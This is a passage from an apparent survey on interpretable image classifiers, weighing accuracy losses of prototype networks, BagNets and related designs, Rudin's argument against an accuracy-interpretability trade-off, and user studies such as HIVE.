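ProtoPNet lost accuracy on all four newer backbones, and its gain on VGG-19 is uncertain. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) retrained ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and got 76.4% with a plain VGG-19 and 79.2% with a version that has normalisation layers. They suspect that Chen and colleagues used the normalised version. If the baseline was a plain VGG-19, normalisation could explain much of the gain.

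Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8%, higher than any standard network in the table. But this compares three networks with one, and combining standard networks usually improves accuracy too. The combined explanation also has 30 prototypes per species. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and a combination of three scored 80.8%.

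The design needed further changes to work with vision transformers. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) reports that ProtoPNet and two of its successors lost accuracy on transformer backbones. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduced ProtoViT, a version for transformers. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists ProtoViT's accuracy on CUB as 85.4%, and the ProtoViT paper gives 84.3% for an ordinary DeiT-Small. Because the two figures come from different papers, the one-point lead is weak evidence that prototypes improved accuracy.

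In the 2025 study, non-parametric prototypes beat earlier prototype networks by 2.4 points with a DINO backbone and by 0.2 with DINOv2, but these leads don't show how prototypes perform relative to a standard network.

Two designs from 2026 do allow that comparison. ProtoQuant leaves a trained backbone unchanged and learns a "codebook" of typical grid vectors as prototypes. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes five prototypes per class in advance and trains the backbone to match them.

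| Design and backbone | Standard network | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| OPAL, ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |

Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL matched or beat its standard counterpart in 39 of 45 comparisons across five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. But they trained every network for 30 passes through the data at the same learning rate, which seems to have suited the standard networks poorly. Their standard ResNet-50 is 12 points less accurate on CUB than the one in *ProtoQuant*, and their ConvNeXt-Base did worse on birds than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoQuant's loss of 0.5 to 2 points is a more credible estimate of how much prototypes reduce accuracy, because its baselines are much stronger.

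### When the highlighted patch is not what matched

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. The box marks the position of the best-matching grid vector, but with a standard backbone that vector's receptive field extends far outside the box.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each CUB test image, they took the highest-scoring prototype and searched for the pixel changes outside its box that would lower its score most. If the box contained everything the network had matched, the score would stay the same.

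The tests covered ProtoPNet and three successors, all with ResNet-34 backbones. TesNet measures similarity differently, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. The shift of the box is the fraction of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

| Network | Fall in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
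|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

All four networks depended on pixels outside the box. The search looks for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would probably have less effect. But a user can't tell from the box how much the surroundings contributed to a particular match.

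Changing the training can reduce the problem. When Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in the training images, the fall in ProtoPNet's similarity shrank from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose to 78.6%. They then added a penalty for any change in the similarity map when everything outside the box was hidden. The fall shrank to 1.7%, with accuracy at 76.5%. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%, and it reduces outside influence but does not rule it out.

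Newer designs score better on this test but still have large receptive fields. With a transformer backbone, ProtoQuant's similarity fell by only 0.07%, yet its box shifted by 20.3%, almost as much as ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues blame the shift on the way current methods draw the box. The small fall in similarity may partly reflect ProtoQuant's steep softmax, which can keep a strong match close to its maximum. Carretero and colleagues describe the patch at a prototype's best position in OPAL as the exact evidence for its score. This holds for the grid vector at that position but not for the patch's pixels, because their backbones also combine information from well beyond the patch.

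#### Similar to the network, different to a person

A second criticism is that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can disagree with human judgement. Its explanation is useful only if the patches it scores as similar also look similar to people, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that it can give high scores to patches that look different and low scores to patches that look alike.

In their "Head on Stomach" experiment, they tried to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the bird while the network still identified the species correctly. They did this by adding noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype showing a head came to match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tested 200 images, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each, and counted an image as a success if at least one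 match moved. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 points.

In their other experiment, which involved no attack, they saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when data come from several sources. People could barely see the difference. The ResNet-34 version scored 82.1% on test images compressed in the same way, but only 46.1% on the originals, because it had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. Its explanations still showed heads matched with heads, so a reader could not tell from them that the compression mattered. Compressing random training images from all species removed most of the gap, with accuracies of 76.6% and 77.7%.

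Mismatches also occur without noise or compression. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), whose network lets the pieces of a prototype shift position to fit the image, reports that the network scored some parts as similar even though they did not correspond in meaning. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) found that, at least on birds, networks whose prototypes match the same body part more consistently also tend to be more accurate.

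### Proto-BagNet

*This actually looks like that* gives ProtoPNet a BagNet backbone with patches of 33 × 33 pixels. Each prototype therefore comes from one such patch in a training image, and the box around a match contains every pixel that affected its score.

Djoumessi and colleagues tested this Proto-BagNet on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. The network has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for drusen. It averages each prototype's five best matches instead of using only the best one, since drusen can appear in several places. The researchers also added a loss term that pushes prototypes apart, because some had turned out to be duplicates.

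The test set had 250 healthy scans and 248 with drusen. The numbers of missed cases follow from the reported sensitivities.

| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Drusen scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 0.999 | 2 |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 0.999 | 6 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 0.999 | 1 |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 0.992 | 15 |

The paper describes these results as comparable, but Proto-BagNet missed 15 cases while ResNet-50 missed two. The small patches account for only part of the difference, since the BagNet without prototypes missed six. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their changes, including the new loss terms, improve the explanations but reduce accuracy.

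The explanations were much more precise than ProtoPNet's, whose prototypes covered almost the entire retina. All five drusen prototypes came from areas with drusen, and an ophthalmologist who saw them without context could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen". On 40 test images she had annotated, 84% of the patches that best matched these prototypes contained drusen.

The researchers also hid everything except the patches that best matched each prototype, and the AUC stayed at 0.992. They take this as evidence of faithfulness, but the design almost guarantees this result. A visible patch keeps the same vector when the rest of the image is hidden, so the scores can change only if a hidden area happens to match a prototype even better. In a more informative test, they hid the patches that matched drusen prototypes, which lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average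 in diseased scans.

Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism still applies when the patches are small. The noise they used lay within the patches that mattered, and JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which fit inside a BagNet patch. Proto-BagNet shows exactly which pixels were compared, but not which of their properties made the two patches similar.

### How much the prototype layer adds

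Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that an ordinary convolutional network already has the form of a prototype network. As in a BagNet, each class's logit is the average of the dot products between the class's weights and the grid vectors. The weights can therefore be treated as a prototype, and each dot product as a similarity score. By this definition, a standard ResNet-34 trained on CUB is a prototype network with 200 prototypes, one per class.

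However, these prototypes are poor examples of their classes. Training places them where they best separate the classes, which need not be close to any real image. On CUB, the average cosine similarity between a class's weights and the representations of its own images was 0.51, compared with 0.93 between the class's average representation and those same images.

Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore keep the trained backbone and replace its last layer with cluster centres. In KMEx, a method from earlier work, the k-means algorithm groups the representations of each class's training images into a few clusters, and a new image gets the class of the nearest centre. Their own version, B4, clusters the vectors at single grid positions, and each position in a new image votes for the class of its nearest centre. STL10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

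| Classifier, ResNet-34 backbone | Birds (CUB) | STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 79.1% | 86.1% |
| KMEx, whole images | 78.6% | 85.6% |
| B4, grid positions | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 66.4% | 72.7% |

KMEx lost only half a point without retraining the backbone, and B4 explained separate regions but lost 3.9 points on birds. The comparison is unfavourable to ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues reported 79.2% for the same backbone on cropped photographs, and Hoffmann and colleagues reproduced that figure. Even so, the small loss with KMEx suggests that an ordinary network's representations are already organised well enough for comparison with examples, without ProtoPNet's special training.

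The new classifiers do not explain the original network exactly. KMEx predicts from the nearest centre, but the original ResNet-34 may classify the same image differently, even though their accuracy is similar. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) avoids this by splitting a trained classifier's weights into several part prototypes without changing its predictions.

A cluster centre is also an average, so the training patch a user sees is only its closest real example. ProtoPNet adds an exact link to clustering, because its replacement step makes each prototype identical to the vector of a real training patch. Neither method changes the receptive field, so a patch from B4 and a ProtoPNet box can both mislead a reader about which pixels produced a match.

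## What interpretability costs in accuracy and what it gives people

The accuracy lost ranges from almost nothing to more than nine points, depending on the design. The scores in the table are accuracies (top-1 for ImageNet), except for IMN's, which is an AUC. An asterisk marks a comparison in which something besides the design may have affected the gap.

| Design | Dataset | Score | Baseline | Gap in points | What a reader can see exactly | What stays opaque |
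|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33* | ImageNet | 66.7% | 76.1% | −9.4 | The contribution of each small patch | How a patch's pixels become a score |
| Sparse BagNet | Retinopathy | 90.6% | 91.4% | −0.8 | The same, with fewer patches that count | The same |
| SENN* | CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 84.7% | −6.9 | Each concept's value and relevance score | What the concepts mean and where the scores come from |
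| IMN | Income | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0 | The weight and value of each column | How the network chose the weights for this row |
| Concept bottleneck | Birds | 80.1% | 83.8% | −3.7 | Concept values and their fixed weights | How the image becomes concept values, and what else they encode |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 76.1% | −0.2 | Each pixel's contribution, given the rest of the image | How the network arrived at its matrix |
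| DkNN | House numbers | 90.9% | 90.6% | +0.3 | Which training examples voted, and their labels | Why the network places them close to the input |
| Neighbour vote, DINOv2* | ImageNet | 83.5% | 86.5% | −3.0 | The same, with each example's share of the vote | The same |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | Birds | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 | Similarity scores, weights and source photographs | Which pixels produced a match, and why |
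| Proto-BagNet | Retinal scans | 96.8% | 99.4% | −2.6 | The same, and which pixels the network compared | Which property made them similar |

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet-33 with a lower starting learning rate than is usual for a ResNet. The SENN figures come from a paper that proposed a competing method. The neighbour vote trails a linear classifier on the same frozen features by 3.0 points. It would trail a fully fine-tuned DINOv2 network, which reached 88.9%, by 5.4 points.

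Gaps in percentage points are also hard to compare across tasks, because when the baseline makes few errors, a small gap can mean several times as many. Proto-BagNet's accuracy was 2.6 points lower than ResNet-50's, but it made 16 errors on 498 scans where ResNet-50 made three. BagNet-33 made 39% more errors than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while the sparse BagNet made about 9% more on retinal photographs.

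### Why the gap varies

The two BagNets show that the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. Both add up scores from patches of 33 × 33 pixels. The sparse version, used for retinopathy, comes much closer to its baseline than the ImageNet version does, even though it has an extra penalty that should lower its accuracy further. This is because an early sign of retinopathy usually fits inside a patch. Many objects in ImageNet photographs are too large to fit, and the arrangement of their parts helps to identify them.

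Designs that restrict the network less usually lose less accuracy but reveal less. BagNet-33 and the B-cos ResNet-50 modify the same network for the same dataset. The B-cos version is over nine points more accurate, but a pixel's contribution may change when any other part of the image changes, whereas a BagNet patch keeps its score whatever surrounds it. DkNN keeps the trained network and changes only the last step, so it reveals nothing about how the network forms its representations.

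SENN doesn't fit this pattern. Any function can be written as a weighted sum with input-dependent weights, so the form of the model cannot explain a seven-point drop in accuracy. The cause must be the small concept encoder, the extra terms in the loss function or poor tuning. A gap in the table therefore applies to one trained model, and a better version of the same design might narrow it.

### Rudin's case that there is often no trade-off

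Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She makes the claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or the size of a loan. She argues that on such data, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as deep networks or large collections of decision trees, if the data is properly prepared.

One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from data on Broward County, Florida:

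1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these data, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is a weak test of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because, as Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is not a machine learning model. But she also cites studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

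Short models also reduce the chance of typing errors because people have fewer values to enter. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin's second example is a 2018 competition on credit risk, whose organisers asked for a black box with an explanation added afterwards. She and her colleagues entered an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

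Interpretability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

#### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best, to explain why accurate interpretable models should exist in so many fields. Because data are finite, many models can be almost equally accurate while disagreeing about individual cases. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that simpler ones can approximate well, so it can include some of those simpler functions too.

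If the best model is correct for about 70% of the 1,000 people in a test set, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.4 points, so it is hard to distinguish from models that score 69% or 71%. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error is only about 0.2 points. The B-cos ResNet-50 scores about 0.2 points below its baseline, and BagNet-33's gap is nearly 50 times as large.

The Rashomon argument shows only that such models are likely to exist. Rudin says she suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, and she acknowledges that the interpretable models in them may be hard to find. CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

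$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point, so the objective can still give up some accuracy to keep the number of rules small. Rudin in effect claims that, in many fields, a few rules come very close to the best accuracy.

### Why photographs are harder

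Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and describes prototype networks as approximately as accurate as the networks they modify. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends this claim to "the most challenging of benchmark datasets" and cites ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models among its evidence. In the table, these two designs lose 3.1 and 3.7 points of accuracy on birds, although concept bottleneck models had no measurable loss on knee X-rays.

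The main argument against extending the claim to photographs is that recognising objects depends on combinations of parts, too many for a short explanation to list. For example, Doshi and colleagues made visual anagrams in which the same pieces form two different animals. A model that scores each piece regardless of its position gives both pictures the same total for every class, so it cannot recognise both animals.

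A designer could add a term for every pair of patches. BagNet-33 has 576 patches, which make 165,600 pairs and almost 32 million groups of three. The sum would still be exact, but it would have too many terms for anyone to read. Concept bottleneck models use larger units, such as "the outline of a wolf", which shortens the explanation but hides how the network recognises the outline.

The argument doesn't refute Rudin, partly because she defines interpretability broadly. She counts a model as interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or follows what is known about the field. By that standard, a B-cos network is arguably interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy. But no design in the table matches ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet while giving each small patch a score independent of the rest of the image.

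### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's claim should hold best for tables of named measurements. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values, so a person can inspect one curve at a time. After 68,500 training runs, Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This wording still allows for a performance gap on some datasets.

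Interpretable neural networks for tables show similar results. IMN's accuracy stayed close to that of its matched baseline on every dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a network that uses sparse autoencoders to make its features interpretable. On two datasets, the network matched every black-box baseline, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On another, it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost and random forests. XNNTab's developers ran these comparisons themselves.

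Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, but only among interpretable models. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the target is a number, and seven methods on 79 two-class classification datasets. They tuned each method separately for every dataset. The study took more than 700,000 training runs.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first in regression. It is an additive model that, in this study, could include up to two interactions between features. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with an additive neural network and polynomial regression. EBM and symbolic regression did not differ significantly when Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks. Ordinary linear models were among the least accurate.

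In classification, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did clearly worse. The scores of logistic regression, decision trees and the other methods overlapped too much for a stable ranking. These results fit Rudin's claim, which is about classifiers, better than the regression results do.

The study compares interpretable models only with each other, so it can't show whether they are less accurate than black-box models. In regression, polynomial models were more accurate than linear ones but had many more terms. In classification, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method. The smaller trees were almost as accurate but took about 100 times as long to train.

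Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind other methods as they grew. Billa and colleagues tripled its training time on ten of the larger datasets, but this made almost no difference. They blame the rule for choosing the final formula, which penalises length so heavily that it picked short formulas even when the data could have supported longer ones. The Rashomon argument suggests a similar pattern. When data are scarce, many models fit about equally well, and a short formula is likely to be among them. More data can reveal patterns that the short formula misses.

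### Whether people can use the explanations

The table lists the information each design provides, but people may not be able to use it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The studies covered BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree) and Grad-CAM (a post-hoc method that draws heatmaps for standard networks).

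The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The last two columns of the table show the results of the second task, separately for images the network had classified correctly and incorrectly.

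| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the correct class, network right | Chose the correct class, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
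| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Built-in explanations had no consistent advantage over Grad-CAM. On birds, participants believed correct predictions 18 points more often than wrong ones with BagNet and 5 points more often with Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, the difference was about 2 points with BagNet and 16 with Grad-CAM. In the four-way choice, participants also did best with Grad-CAM when the network was right. When it was wrong, they did little better than guessing with either method.

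The studies had no condition without explanations, because participants would have had nothing to base their answers on. The studies therefore can't show whether explanations help people more than a prediction alone does.

#### Exact explanations that people misread

BagNet's results show that people can misread even an exact explanation. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted. A BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest map. They succeeded 50.4% of the time on bird images that the network classified correctly and 30.0% of the time on those it got wrong. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps of the leading classes look too similar. Participants saw four separate maps, and subtracting one from another might have made the differences clearer.

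The full explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree were too long to show to participants. ProtoPNet explains each prediction with ten prototypes, along with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, so the researchers showed mainly the matched patches. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. They did poorly even though they understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly.

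*HIVE* hides the similarity scores and groups the prototypes by class. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these changes misrepresent how prototype networks reach a decision. It also objects that *HIVE* asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people give unreliably. These criticisms make the results weaker evidence about the complete explanations. But the complete explanations were too complex for the pilot participants, so a fairer test might need experts or more training for participants.

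Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. For ProtoPNet, where a negative correlation would have meant agreement, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values suggest that each calculation used only about ten data points, which is too few to rule out moderate agreement.

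Automatic tests predicted people's responses poorly. For Grad-CAM, how well a heatmap located the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction, so a high localization score doesn't show that a heatmap helps its users.

The participants in *HIVE* were not experts, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. The ophthalmologists were more accurate with the sparse BagNet than without AI, but most of their improvement came from the prediction alone. *HIVE* also did not test nearest-neighbour classifiers. ProtoPNet is the closest design it covers, but judging whether two patches match is a different task from looking through whole training images and their labels.

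#### How much accuracy people would give up

After learning how well they had done, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. On average, they wanted 6.2 points more for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, 8.2 for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for autonomous driving. All the accuracy gaps in the first table are smaller than 10.9 points, so by this standard even BagNet-33's loss would be acceptable for autonomous driving. But participants had believed most of the wrong predictions they saw, so their preference for explanations is not evidence that explanations would help them catch the extra errors.
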